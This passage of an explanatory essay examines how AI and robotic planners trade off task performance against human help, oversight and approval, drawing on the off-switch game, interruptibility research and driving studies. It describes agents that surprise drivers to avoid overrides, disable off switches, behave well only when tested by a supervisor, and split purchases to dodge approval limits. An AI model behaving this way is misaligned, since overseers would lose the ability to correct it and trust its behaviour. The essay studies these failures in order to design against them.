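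An overcautious helper causes the opposite error. One simulated driver in the 2022 experiments took over in bad weather, although weather had no effect on the simulated car. The extended system learned to predict this and became level-optimal for him, so it gave him control when he didn't need to take it. Another driver took over when traffic built up behind the car, even if waiting was the safe choice. A car that learns from such overrides may treat safe waiting as a mistake.

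Conditions can also change after a system has gained more autonomy. The competence-aware car stopped receiving feedback once it did everything unsupervised, so it would have no new feedback to show that its competence had fallen. When engineers modify a system, Basich suggests returning it to a lower level of autonomy in every state that the change affects. This works for a planned update but not for a change that nobody notices, such as a sensor that slowly deteriorates. Occasional supervised checks could help with those changes. If a person watched a random one in twenty actions, and a fault made one action in ten go wrong, she would see a failure about once every 200 actions. Rigter and colleagues' robot can detect a drop in competence more easily because it finds out after every attempt whether it succeeded.

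In the real driving experiment, somebody had to rescue a small robot from a doorway after each of its 60 failures. A car can't learn to overtake through failures like these. In the 2022 simulation of overtaking, the car needed slightly more than 100 overrides to become level-optimal in all reachable states, partly because a stricter rule limited when it could try new levels. If each override corrected a dangerous move, a real driver who caught 99 in 100 such moves would have a 37 per cent chance of catching all of the first 100. The car could do this part of its learning in simulation, but a simulator may leave out the black ice or fog that would make a real driver take over.

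## What goes wrong when a system is rewarded for needing little help?

Basich and colleagues' simulated car learned to avoid the centre of Amherst because its driver would have had to help it more often there. Designers penalise help to get this kind of result. But if each override adds a penalty of 10, the total also falls when the driver overrides less often for reasons other than safer driving. Suppose one turn in ten is dangerous and the driver stops every dangerous turn, so the penalty averages 1 point per turn. If the car learns to make half as many dangerous turns, the average penalty halves. It also halves if the car makes just as many dangerous turns but starts each turn so abruptly that the driver stops only half of the dangerous ones.

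The second car gains from surprising its driver only if an uncaught dangerous turn loses it fewer than 10 points. If its reward subtracts 20 points for the average harm of such a turn, the car has no incentive to surprise the driver. If the reward subtracts points only for actual collisions, and these are rare enough that the penalty averages 5 points per dangerous turn, the car does have that incentive.

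### The off-switch game

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied when a machine would let a person stop it. A robot is considering an action with value U to a person. It can act at once, which yields U, or switch itself off, which yields 0. It can also tell her its plan and wait for her to allow it or switch the robot off. Acting at once covers any way of bypassing her, including disabling the off switch. The robot aims to maximise value for her, but only she knows U.

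Suppose U, the value of the robot's action to the person, is 10 with probability 0.9 and −20 with probability 0.1. Acting at once is worth 9 − 2 = 7. If the robot waits, the person allows the action when U is 10 and stops it when U is −20, so waiting is worth 9. The 2-point difference is the expected harm she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that, if the person is rational, waiting is never worse than the other options and is strictly better when the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative.

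In this game, the robot loses nothing by waiting. If it instead loses c, waiting is worth 9 − c, and the robot acts without asking whenever c is above 2. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) credits Freedman and Gleave (2022) with showing that the main results require human feedback to carry no penalty. Penalizing a system for needing help violates that condition.

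A robot is right to act alone if the person's time is worth 3 points and using it would prevent only 2 points of harm. But it can act alone when it shouldn't if the penalty exceeds the value of the person's time or if it underestimates the risk. Suppose it estimates the probability of the bad outcome at 0.02 instead of 0.1, so that waiting seems to gain only 0.4 points. A penalty of 0.5 is then enough to make it act alone, although waiting would have gained 1.5 points after the penalty. With no penalty, it would still have waited despite underestimating the risk.

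### Objections to the game

The person in the game never makes a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car driving a toddler to preschool, which should not let the toddler switch it off. In the numerical example, if the person stops good actions by mistake with probability q, waiting is worth 9(1 − q), which is less than 7 once q exceeds about 22 per cent.

They also analyse a "noisily rational" person, who errs mostly when little is at stake. The robot then has to weigh its uncertainty about her preferences against her unreliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) relaxes this model of human error. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) finds that with an imperfectly rational person, the robot keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain about her preferences, though this uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will defer.

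Designers can't solve the problem by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because a robot that knows nothing about what people want can't propose anything useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also concede that their game has only one round and that the person is the robot's only source of information. With another source, the robot might disable the off switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself.

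Garber and colleagues question the assumption that the person knows everything the machine knows. In their example, a user's computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only she knows which. An assistant has code for deleting her files that works on only one version, and only the assistant knows which one. All four combinations of computer version and code version are equally likely, and refusing to run the code is worth 0.

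| | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| User has 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| User has 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user has to decide without knowing which code it has. Her best policy is to refuse if she has version 1.0 and agree if she has 2.0, which gives an average payoff of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. The average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75 if the assistant runs the code for 1.0 without asking and asks only about the code for 2.0. So acting without asking can be best even when the user is rational and asking her has no penalty.

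If the assistant can tell her which code it has, she can make every decision correctly, and the average rises to (3 + 5)/4 = 2. The argument for deferring therefore holds again when a request includes everything the assistant knows. It may not hold when the request includes only part of that information, because Garber and colleagues also prove that limited communication can make the assistant defer less than it would with no communication.

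### Learning from interruptions

A learning system may come to avoid interruptions even without a penalty for them, because it usually earns less when somebody stops it. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside, a person has to switch it off and carry it in, so it earns nothing. If each trip counts as one job, working outside earns 0.5 on average. The robot therefore learns to stay indoors, although its designers rated the outdoor work more highly. A penalty of 0.2 for each rescue would lower the average to 0.4 and strengthen this bias.

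Orseau and Armstrong address this problem by treating an interruption as a temporary replacement of the robot's policy instead of an event in its environment. A robot is safely interruptible if it eventually learns to act as though nobody would ever interrupt it again. It then neither avoids nor seeks interruptions.

Some learning methods, such as Q-learning, already ignore interruptions. Q-learning estimates a state's value from the best action available there, so its estimate for being outside is 1 however often somebody carries the robot in. Sarsa uses the action that actually follows, so it learns the average of 0.5. Orseau and Armstrong show how to modify Sarsa so that it also ignores interruptions.

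The proofs for these methods require the robot to keep trying every action in every state, so interruptions must not become certain too quickly. They also assume that the designers have given the robot the correct reward for its task. *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026) extends the framework to drones with several supervisors and adds the probability that a supervisor hands control back.

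Safe interruptibility conflicts with planning to need less help. The car in Amherst predicted where its driver would step in and changed its route accordingly, which a safely interruptible learner would not do. Simply adding an override penalty to Q-learning could also make the car less likely to stop by itself if the driver's override is an emergency stop, because the method would attribute the penalty to stopping.

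Langlois and Everitt tested how several learning methods respond to a supervisor in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021). In one test, the agent chooses whether to do a job in simulation or in reality. Honest work earns 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, and exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 1 point more in either. If the agent chooses reality, the supervisor first runs its policy in simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real job and the agent receives a reward of −3.

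One version of Sarsa in the test learns from the actions its own policy would choose, and another learns from the actions that actually occur. The evolution strategy tries whole policies and favours those that receive the most reward.

| Method | Chooses | In simulation | In reality | Usual reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
| Sarsa with its own actions | Reality | Exploits | Tries to exploit | −3 |
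| Sarsa with actual actions | Simulation | Exploits | Would exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Works honestly | Exploits | 3 |

Each method consistently led to the same policy across all 100 training runs. Agents trained with the first two methods ignored the supervisor, and the supervisor kept catching them. Those trained with the third avoided the setting with supervision. Those trained with the evolution strategy behaved well in the supervisor's test and exploited the flaw afterwards. A designer who compared the agents only by reward and number of interventions would choose the ones trained with the evolution strategy. Langlois and Everitt argue that the first two methods are preferable, because the supervisor can see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

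Two other small test worlds showed a drawback of ignoring interventions. In one, an agent could disable its off switch on the way to a goal. In the other, it could drink whisky, which earned a small reward but made its later moves erratic. Q-learning and the first version of Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky, while the other two methods disabled the switch and avoided the whisky. A method that learns as though its actions will always be carried out doesn't learn to avoid things that interfere with them, such as the whisky. These worlds have only a few states, so they show each method's tendency but not how often a deployed system would do the same.

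### California's disengagement reports

Counting interventions can mislead even when the machine hasn't learned to influence the count. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) used to require companies testing self-driving cars to report every "disengagement", meaning every time the car left autonomous mode. The reports included precautionary and routine interventions, according to the DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons*, which explains the newer rules.

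Suppose two companies each drive 10,000 miles. The first tells its test drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy. They do so 20 times, although the car would have failed only twice. The second tells its drivers to wait as long as they can. They take over five times, and four of those takeovers are necessary. The first company reports one disengagement per 500 miles and the second reports one per 2,000, even though the second company's cars need help twice as often. Either company could also improve its figure by testing on easier roads.

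The DMV dropped the requirement because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Companies must now report when a test driver takes over because a malfunction or degradation prevents the system from driving reliably. Commenters had proposed this measure, partly to avoid the burden of reporting routine takeovers. The DMV adopted the new rules on 28 April 2026, according to Reuters' *California adopts new rules allowing manufacturers to test and deploy heavy-duty autonomous* (2026). Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some provisions applied immediately and others are being phased in.

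Under the new measure, a cautious test driver no longer makes the car look worse, but somebody has to decide whether the system failed. If every sensor works and the car still misjudges a cyclist, a company might argue that nothing malfunctioned. The number of reported failures would then depend partly on how companies interpret the definition.

Other measures make this harder to exploit. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* also lists hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled. A driver who waits until the last moment may have to brake hard, so telling drivers to intervene less could make the braking figures worse. According to the legal blog Inside Global Tech, what a company must report depends on its permit and on whether the vehicle needs a driver. For example, companies report immobilisations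 only for vehicles operating without a driver. It may therefore remain difficult to compare a company that uses test drivers with one that doesn't.

### People who are rarely asked

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described another problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), an essay about process plants and aircraft. Designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to the operator, so the person they consider unreliable has to handle the hardest problems. The operator needs manual skill, a good understanding of the process, and up-to-date knowledge of its state. People maintain all three by doing the work, which is now automated. Monitoring the machine isn't an adequate substitute, because people can't pay close attention for long to something that almost never goes wrong. Bainbridge concluded that the automatic systems that least often need human intervention may require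 the most investment in operator training.

Reducing help can still be worthwhile. Suppose an operator who takes over 50 times a year fails in 5 per cent of takeovers, and one who takes over four times a year fails in 20 per cent. Failures fall from 2.5 a year to 0.8. But if the machine has learned to handle all the easy cases, the four that remain are probably the most dangerous. Total harm rises if a failure in one of them does more than about three times as much harm as an average failure did before.

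If the planner in this example assumed a constant failure rate, it would overestimate the benefit of reducing help, predicting 0.2 failures a year when there would be 0.8. To avoid this, it would need to include the operator's recent practice in its state, much as Shekhar and colleagues include the operator's engagement.

### Asking questions to keep people involved

One remedy is for the machine to ask for help more often than it needs to. Roy, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *I Need Your Help... or Do I?*, call this performative autonomy, in which a robot acts less capable than it is so that the person keeps track of what is happening.

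They tested it with 264 people recruited online, who spent eight minutes watching a simulated robot carry cargo inside the International Space Station. Every 80 seconds the robot found a storage berth blocked. Depending on the participant, it solved the problem silently, proposed a solution and asked for a yes or no, or asked an open question about which option to choose. Participants also had to repeat numbers from a sequence, either the latest number, which was easy, or the one from two steps earlier, which was demanding. From time to time the screen went blank, and they had to say which of three berths was blocked.

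In this experiment the robot always knew the right solution. Participants answered correctly 62 per cent of the time when the robot asked open questions, 60 per cent when it asked yes-or-no questions, and 44 per cent when it was silent. The questions helped at all three levels of workload and did not measurably affect how heavy participants felt their workload was.

The second experiment, with 318 people, used a robot that was confident but misjudged at least three of its five placements. With this robot, the benefit depended on the workload and the type of question.

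| Workload in the second experiment | Silent robot | Yes-or-no questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 59% | 34% | 53% |
| High | 38% | 38% | 57% |

At low workload, open questions brought no benefit, and yes-or-no questions made people considerably less aware of which berth was blocked. At medium workload, the three robots did not clearly differ. Asking questions was better than staying silent only when the questions were open and the workload was high.

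Open questions also led to better decisions than yes-or-no questions, with 78 per cent of answers correct against 54 per cent, and took less time to answer, at 8.7 seconds each against 15.9. Roy and colleagues suggest that a yes-or-no question makes a person work out the best option and then compare it with the robot's. If she rejects the proposal, she has to answer a second question. They note that yes-or-no questions may have one advantage, since a bad proposal shows her that the robot's judgement is faulty.

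These experiments tested awareness over a few minutes, so they don't show whether unnecessary questions preserve skill over months. The awareness test also covered blocked berths, as did the robot's questions, and participants might have learned less about anything the robot didn't mention. Even so, the first experiment is evidence against treating every avoidable question as waste. Five open questions at 8.7 seconds each take only about 44 seconds out of eight minutes.

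### Asking before somebody steps in

A request for help can also prevent an intervention. In the experiments in *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), a person supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from shelves. The robot could try by itself or ask her to steer its arm. She could interrupt an attempt she expected to fail and do the job herself. A successful attempt scored 3 points, a request 1, an interruption 0 and a failure −4.

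In a model fitted to usable data from 33 participants, the supervisor's trust is hidden and either high or low. The robot succeeded in 97 per cent of easy attempts and 75 per cent of hard ones. According to the model, people let it continue with a hard attempt 94 per cent of the time when their trust was high and 43 per cent when it was low. Under the model's best policy, the robot never asks for help with easy objects, and it asks for help with hard ones unless the probability of high trust is above about 0.73.

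The researchers compared this policy with one that ignored trust and therefore never asked for help. Among 18 new participants with usable data, the median score was 84 with the trust-aware policy and 69 without it. Participants also reported trusting the robot more after working with the trust-aware version. In a follow-up, *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (2024), supervisors had to track a target while overseeing the robot. A policy that considered both trust and attention to the tracking task led to 16 interruptions, compared with 23 for a robot that always tried by itself.

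The benefit probably came from avoiding interruptions more than from rebuilding trust. An uninterrupted attempt at a hard object scores 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. The possibility of interruption lowers this to about 1.18 when trust is high and 0.54 when it is low, while asking scores 1. A robot that considered only the current object would ask whenever the probability of high trust was below 0.73, the same threshold as in the full policy. The model's estimate that asking restores lost trust 13 per cent of the time is also very uncertain, with a standard error of 17 percentage points.

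The result depends on scoring a request above an interruption, although the person does the same manual work in both cases. If both scored 0, the robot would do best never to ask. Requests are preferable because a supervisor who expects the robot to ask at the right time doesn't have to watch it as closely. A designer who penalised requests but not interruptions would get a robot that asked less and made its supervisor intervene more.

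### Repairing the penalty

In the numerical version of the off-switch game, suppose the person's time is worth 1 point but the designer has set the penalty for waiting at 3. The robot should wait, since 9 − 1 is more than 7, but it acts without waiting because 9 − 3 is less than 7. If the designer can measure the value of the person's time more accurately, the simplest fix is to lower the penalty to 1. Other fixes change what the penalty applies to.

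One remedy is to penalise only avoidable help. This fails if the designer decides with hindsight what was avoidable. The action turns out to be good nine times out of ten, and in those cases the person's approval looks unnecessary. A penalty of 3 in those cases averages 2.7, which is more than the 2 points of expected harm from acting alone, so the robot still doesn't ask. The designer has to ask instead whether the help was worth the person's time, given what the robot could have known beforehand. Here it was, since the person's time counts for only 1 point. But the estimate of harm shouldn't come from the robot. If it puts the risk at 0.02, it will classify help it needs as avoidable. A record of similar actions, or a separate test of the robot's overask and overstep rates, would be a better basis.

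The designer could also penalise failure to ask. If every bad action taken without asking loses a further m points, acting alone is worth 7 − 0.1m, and the robot waits once m is above 10. If people discover only a quarter of the bad actions, m has to be above 40 for the robot to wait. The robot then gains by making discovery less likely, which is the original problem in another form. Checking a random sample of the actions taken without asking would help, as long as the robot can't influence which ones people check or what they find.

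This penalty can also prevent good decisions. In the file-deletion example, the assistant is right to run the code for 1.0 without asking, although it fails half the time. A large enough penalty for those failures would make it discard that code, lowering the average value from 1.75 to 1.25. The designer would do better to penalise a failure to ask only when a question that included the assistant's own information would have improved the decision.

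The third repair is to leave approvals and stops out of the penalty, so that the robot gains nothing by avoiding oversight. In the numerical example, waiting is then worth 9 to the robot and it waits. But it would also wait if the chance of a bad outcome were one in a thousand, using 1 point of somebody's time to prevent 0.02 points of expected harm. The designer, not the robot, therefore has to decide which actions need approval. People may have moral or legal reasons to require approval for some actions even when the robot would almost certainly be right.

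Even without the penalty, the robot still loses time waiting for approval. If approval takes four minutes and each minute loses a point on the task, waiting is worth 5 and acting alone is again better. The designer could give those points back, an approach Orseau and Armstrong trace to Armstrong's earlier work on compensatory rewards. Too much compensation would make the robot seek approvals it doesn't need.

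Overrides are the hardest case because they are both help and oversight. If the designer of the car in Amherst exempts them, the car has less incentive to drive better. If she penalises them, the car may have an incentive to surprise its driver. She could instead penalise dangerous turns, whether or not the driver stops them. With one dangerous turn in ten and a penalty of 10, the car loses an average of 1 point per turn whether the driver catches all of them or half, so it gains nothing by surprising the driver. Somebody would have to judge which turns were dangerous from recordings that the car can't alter, and would sometimes get it wrong.

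## Should needing less help be an objective in its own right?

The designer of the car in Amherst could penalise dangerous turns instead of overrides. This better reward for driving would do what the penalty on help did badly. One could argue from this that no planner needs a separate objective for human help, because the reward either already accounts for every drawback of that help or can be corrected to do so.

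Suppose the total includes all the trouble that helping causes. RECEPTION has a task value of 95, and the receptionist's time, lost concentration and annoyance together take off 1.5 points, so its total is 93.5. Another plan needs no help and has a task value of 93.5, so the two plans tie and the planner can choose either. If it prefers the plan without help because nobody has to help, it counts the receptionist's trouble twice. Slack would make this worse. With a slack of 1 point, the planner could choose a plan without help that is worth only 92.6, giving up 0.9 points to avoid trouble that the total already includes.

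Now suppose LIFT and RECEPTION tie at 95 only because the reward leaves out the time of the people who press the buttons and open the gate. The designer should then add that time to the reward, which breaks the tie. In both cases, a separate objective seems unnecessary.

### Who pays for the help

This argument leaves out who bears the burden of helping. A delivery company loses nothing when a receptionist in somebody else's building opens a gate for its robot. If the reward is meant to measure what the company gains and loses, it is complete, and LIFT and RECEPTION tie, though they would differ for the people who help.

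If the company had to pay each helper a fee she was willing to accept, its reward would reflect the burden on her without anyone having to estimate it. This could work for a remote operator who earns a fee per takeover. It works less well for an operator on a fixed salary, because the company pays nothing extra when she has to do another takeover. It doesn't work for passers-by, because nobody would negotiate a fee for pressing a lift button.

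The designer could instead add up everyone's gains and losses. Interrupting the receptionist would then count as worthwhile whenever the parcel's recipient gains more than she loses, even though she gets nothing in return. Most people accept this for an occasional favour, but they might not accept it twenty times a day for a company that doesn't employ them. If the planner reports help separately, the building's manager can see this burden and limit it, for instance to ten requests a day to any one person, without first deciding how many points a favour is worth.

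A large penalty for the eleventh request would mathematically have the same effect as the limit, so a defender of the single reward can call the limit just another repair. But the size of the penalty would depend on what the company, the manager and the receptionist agree is fair, and the designer can't discover that by measuring the receptionist's time more accurately.

### What a designer knows without a price

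The penalty for using help is hard to set even when the same person owns the task and gives the help. Tan and colleagues note that a suitable penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. With a penalty of 3 points per minute, RECEPTION is worth 93.5 and NIGHT 94, so the planner chooses NIGHT. If a programmer later multiplies all the task rewards by five but forgets to scale the penalty, RECEPTION is worth 473.5 and NIGHT 470, and the robot starts disturbing the receptionist again. A strict ordering of the objectives would give the same plan before and after the change, although a slack of 1 point would have to become 5.

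A strict order also lets a designer use partial knowledge. She may not know whether saving a minute of help is worth a tenth of a point or ten points, but be sure that it is worth something. That is enough to choose RECEPTION over LIFT, whatever the exact value, unless she is concerned that the same receptionist answers every request.

Ranking help below the task doesn't settle the choice between RECEPTION and RAMP, because RAMP needs fewer requests but more minutes of work. The designer still has to decide how many minutes are as bad as one interruption. This is probably easier than comparing minutes with successful deliveries, because she can ask the helpers.

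The claim that a lower-ranked objective needs no exchange rate is therefore right when plans tie on task value but misleading otherwise. A planner that strictly ranks task value above reducing help would use a week of somebody's time to raise the task value from 95 to 95.001. That ranking amounts to an extreme exchange rate, which few designers would choose explicitly.

### Prices and ranks

Designers and researchers have taken four main positions on this question. Some penalize help within a single reward, and some treat reducing help as secondary to completing the task. Others care mainly that a system can manage when nobody helps, and still others think people should take part even when the machine doesn't need them.

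Rigter and colleagues give help a weight in the planner's objective by penalising both demonstrations and failures in units of human time. Mahmud and colleagues also give help a weight, and their extended planner gave up task reward for a large reduction in its operators' work. The best argument for a weight is that it makes decisions consistent with each other. Suppose a robot works in two buildings, with a slack of 1 point in each. In one, it gives up a full point to save half a minute of help. In the other, it does not give up 1.1 points to save an hour. Reversing both decisions would lose only 0.1 points more and save another 59.5 minutes. Any weight between 0.02 and 2 points per minute would have led to the better pair of decisions.

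If the penalty for help accounts for everything that makes help undesirable, the planner can choose either of two plans with equal totals, regardless of how much help each one needs. If the penalty is only an estimate, the designer has a reason to consider the amount of help again. For example, a plan that scores 95 points with help, before the penalty, ties with one that scores 93.5 without help only if the penalty is estimated at exactly 1.5 points.

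Wray, Zilberstein and Mouaddib rank the objectives in their planners for semi-autonomous cars instead of weighting them. Their best argument is the practical one that a designer can often say which objective matters more long before she can say by how much. When two plans do equally well on the task, their method chooses the one that does better on the next objective.

In Zilberstein's 2015 proposal, the planner first makes sure that the system stays in live states, and only then minimises the cost of reaching the goal. He chose this order because a robot often has to act before it has finished planning. He hypothesised that it could find a fairly small plan that covers every danger, even if the plan doesn't yet lead all the way to the goal. Human help could be part of the cost in the second objective or form a third objective. Either way, the planner would compare plans by the help they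 need only after rejecting any that could lead to a dead end.

### Help that may not come

Another reason to avoid depending on people, reflected in Zilberstein's order, is that they may not respond. He points out that people's ability changes as they learn, that even skilled people make mistakes, and that tiredness affects how long they take to switch tasks. A designer with this concern should consider what happens when a request gets no answer, as well as how often the robot asks for help.

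| Plan | Expected requests | If nobody answers |
|---|---|---|
| LIFT | 2 | The robot waits for the next person |
| RAMP | 0.2 | The robot stays stuck until its battery runs out |
| RECEPTION | 1 | The robot turns back and finds another way |

RAMP makes the fewest requests, but it is the only one of these plans that can reach a dead end. A designer who wants independence from helpers should therefore reject it in a tie, while one who only counts requests would choose it. A strong semi-autonomous system may need help more often than a weak one, for example every day rather than once a year.

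One could object that a good planner already accounts for unreliable helpers. For example, if the receptionist is away for one delivery in fifteen, RECEPTION ties with NIGHT at 94. Uncertainty about that rate doesn't by itself favour NIGHT. If the rate is equally likely to be zero or two in fifteen, RECEPTION is worth 95 or 93, which still averages 94.

Independence deserves extra weight only if the estimate of human availability is more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic. It often is, because designers tend to measure availability early and on ordinary days, when it is high. The CoBots waited longer at the lift once people became less curious about them, and Waymo's remote staff answered quickly until hundreds of cars requested help at once. If the estimate is likely to be too optimistic, a planner would be right to choose NIGHT when it ties with RECEPTION. But if the designer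 knew how optimistic her estimate was, she could correct it and wouldn't need to give independence extra weight.

### People who want to take part

The fourth position reverses the objective and treats human participation as good in itself. Tan and colleagues limited how often a machine may override its user, partly because people who rely on assistive robots may want to feel as independent as possible. For such a user, a robot that does everything without being asked could be worse than one that needs her help.

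*Is More Autonomy Always Better?* (Bhattacharjee, Gordon and colleagues, 2020) tested this with a robot arm that feeds people fruit on a fork. Ten people with impaired mobility, aged 28 to 57, used it in a laboratory. In the low-autonomy version, the user chose how the fork should pick up the fruit, how it should approach the mouth, and when. Three other versions each automated one of these choices. They tried the low-autonomy version once and each of the others twice, once without a mistake and once with a deliberate one that the robot corrected after one try. Eight more people watched videos of an actor using the same versions.

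Neither group's ratings differed significantly between versions. In the laboratory, participants leaned towards the low-autonomy version for daily use, although they agreed it took more effort than a fully autonomous version they had tried earlier. Automating a single choice didn't appear to reduce the effort.

A study of ten people can easily miss a real preference, so these results don't show that users are indifferent. They also don't show that users would rather make every choice than none, because the fully autonomous version was not included when ratings were compared. Participants with more severe impairments gave significantly higher scores on the questions about control and effort than those with milder ones, so one level of autonomy may not suit everybody.

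Users were fairly tolerant of mistakes. On average, they said they would accept errors about 30 per cent of the time when the robot picked up food and 25 per cent when it brought the food to the mouth. Nobody noticed a deliberate delay of five extra seconds before the robot approached.

Their comments were more specific than their ratings. One participant wanted to give a single command and leave everything else to the robot, except the speed. Another wanted the robot to act alone until something went wrong, and then ask him what to do. A third had access to a similar arm without autonomous features, and estimated that steering one piece of fruit to his mouth with it would take about 45 minutes, compared with an average of a minute and a half per trial in the study. These users wanted to control particular things, and few people would want so much control that a meal took hours.

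Several of them also valued eating without another person present. The robot's need for its user's input differs from the user's need for a caregiver, and reducing one can increase the other. If a robot stops asking how to pick up strawberries and drops more of them, the user makes fewer choices but has to call her caregiver more often.

Later researchers have sometimes made the result sound firmer than it is. Jonnavittula, Mehta and Losey (2022), in *SARI*, cite it, together with a study from 2016, as showing that disabled users prefer shared autonomy to both full autonomy and full manual control. Their own robot arm learns from the movements that a user repeats, such as opening the fridge. It combines the two sets of commands as

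movement = β × robot's command + (1 − β) × user's command,

where β is between 0 and 1. The robot raises β when the user's movements resemble something it has seen before, and returns control when it is unsure.

Jonnavittula and colleagues tested this arm in two studies with non-disabled people and a pilot study with one disabled user. They report that it matched existing methods on tasks those methods already knew and did better on new tasks. This is a good reason to keep the user involved, but only because she knows what she is trying to do and the robot may not. It would no longer be a good reason if the robot could learn her tasks some other way.

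Some evidence suggests that people value participation for other reasons. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (2026) reports a finding by Diebel and colleagues (2025) that people consider a decision less fair, and trust the official less, when the official delegates it entirely to AI than when a person and the AI decide jointly. But people may consider joint decisions fairer because they expect fewer mistakes. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to compare procedures that people believe are equally accurate.

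If participation is good in itself, a planner should break ties in favor of the plan that involves the person more, provided she wants to be involved. This applies to someone eating her own dinner, but hardly to the passers-by in LIFT, who have no interest in the parcel and didn't ask to help deliver it.

### Abilities, wishes and permission

Much of the disagreement comes from treating all human involvement as one quantity. A person can supply an ability the machine lacks, tell it what people want, or give it permission.

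A person who presses a lift button for a robot gives it an ability it lacks. If the building installs a wireless control that lets the robot call the lift itself, the parcel still arrives and nobody has to stop to help. Less involvement is clearly better in this case, as long as the control works and somebody can still press the button when it doesn't. When the ability is a difficult skill such as driving, less involvement also means the person gets less practice, and that loss has to be weighed against the effort saved.

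Asking a user for less help is better only if she can still make the choices she wants to make. When a robot feeds someone, for example, her choice of the next bite tells it what she wants. Suppose a meal has 20 bites and the robot predicts each choice correctly 90 per cent of the time. If it stops asking, she gives 20 fewer answers but gets about two bites she didn't want. She may think this a good exchange, or she may enjoy choosing. A robot that remembers she never eats cantaloupe also needs fewer answers, but it is using an answer she already gave, whereas one that ignores her choices because its predictions are usually right replaces her wishes with a guess.

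Permission is different because the machine may be able to act without it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) defines an autonomous agent as one over which nobody retains authority. By this definition, a car that drives itself isn't autonomous if its owner sets the destination and can override the trip, however rarely she does. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Feng and colleagues (2025) argue that designers can choose a system's autonomy independently of its capability, and that tests should therefore measure how much user involvement the system requests as well as how well it performs.

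An office agent that is allowed to spend up to £200 without approval might have to buy equipment for £1,000. It could avoid needing approval by finding a suitable second-hand set for £180, which is unobjectionable. It could also split the original purchase into five orders of £200, but that would defeat the purpose of the limit. A planner that only minimises requests would not distinguish between these plans. The designer has to let the agent avoid the expensive purchase, but not make the same purchase without approval.

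More requests for permission aren't always better. A manager with an hour a day for approvals can spend 12 seconds on each of 300 requests or three minutes on each of 20. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) acknowledges that people can't approve every action of an agent that carries out long tasks. It recommends basing approval requirements on how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is, and relaxing them as the agent proves reliable. The manager may therefore be right to raise the limit from £200 to £500 after a year of good purchases. Approvals then fall because she decided they should, based on evidence, and not because the agent rearranged its orders.

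### The case for keeping people in control

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that people should always retain some control. They divide AI agents into five levels according to how much of a program's behaviour the AI model determines. At the lowest level, the model's output doesn't affect what the program does next. At the highest, which they call full autonomy, the model writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance.

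They then examine how the benefits and risks for 14 values, including accuracy, privacy and safety, change from level to level. Some benefits grow with autonomy. For example, an accurate agent can save its user more time if it is allowed to do more alone. But an error in one step can spread through the following steps, and an agent with access to a bank account could empty it. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that the risks to people rise as users give up more control, that full autonomy has no clear benefit, and that semi-autonomous systems offer a better balance.

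One of their examples comes from 1980, when computers falsely showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles flying towards North America. Bomber crews ran to their stations before people compared separate warning systems and discovered the mistake. On almost any other day, this check would have looked like unnecessary human work.

Their conclusion rests on examples, product descriptions and earlier research, not on measured rates of harm at each level. Their definition combines what a system can do with what people allow it to do. An agent that writes and runs its own code may work in a closed environment that its user can shut down, while a much simpler program may be impossible to stop in time. For a planner, whether people can still intervene matters more than whether the agent writes code.

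Supporters of full autonomy have several replies, some of which the paper itself considers. A fully autonomous system might help researchers understand human intelligence, or compensate for human error and irrationality. Artificial general intelligence, AI with human-level ability across most tasks, might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change, and some writers think it would have to be fully autonomous. Mitchell and colleagues answer that people should keep some control over such a system too.

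*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) supports the same conclusion but defines full autonomy as the ability to develop one's own objectives without responsible human oversight. A robot that delivers parcels without ever needing help is not fully autonomous in this sense, because people still decide what it delivers. On the other side, Adewumi and colleagues cite Liu and colleagues (2023), who advocated fully autonomous AI, and Riesen (2022), who made a moral case for autonomous weapons that reliably obey the laws of war. Adewumi and colleagues object that Riesen doesn't explain whose laws these are or how anyone would verify that the weapons reliably obey them.

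The opponents of full autonomy also disagree about how long their case will hold. *A Call for Collaborative Intelligence* (2025) criticises the assumption that less human involvement is desirable in itself, but its objection to full autonomy is based on the risks and limitations of current systems, so it would weaken if agents became reliable enough. Adewumi and colleagues reject any time limit because they think some of their arguments would apply to any future system. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* mentions that it becomes harder to trace who is accountable for what an autonomous system does, a concern that reliability alone wouldn't remove.

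A more serious difficulty is that keeping a person involved may not keep them in control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends that people work with AI systems where mistakes could do great harm, but notes that this is often impractical. Some decisions happen too fast, and people tend to trust automated systems more than they should.

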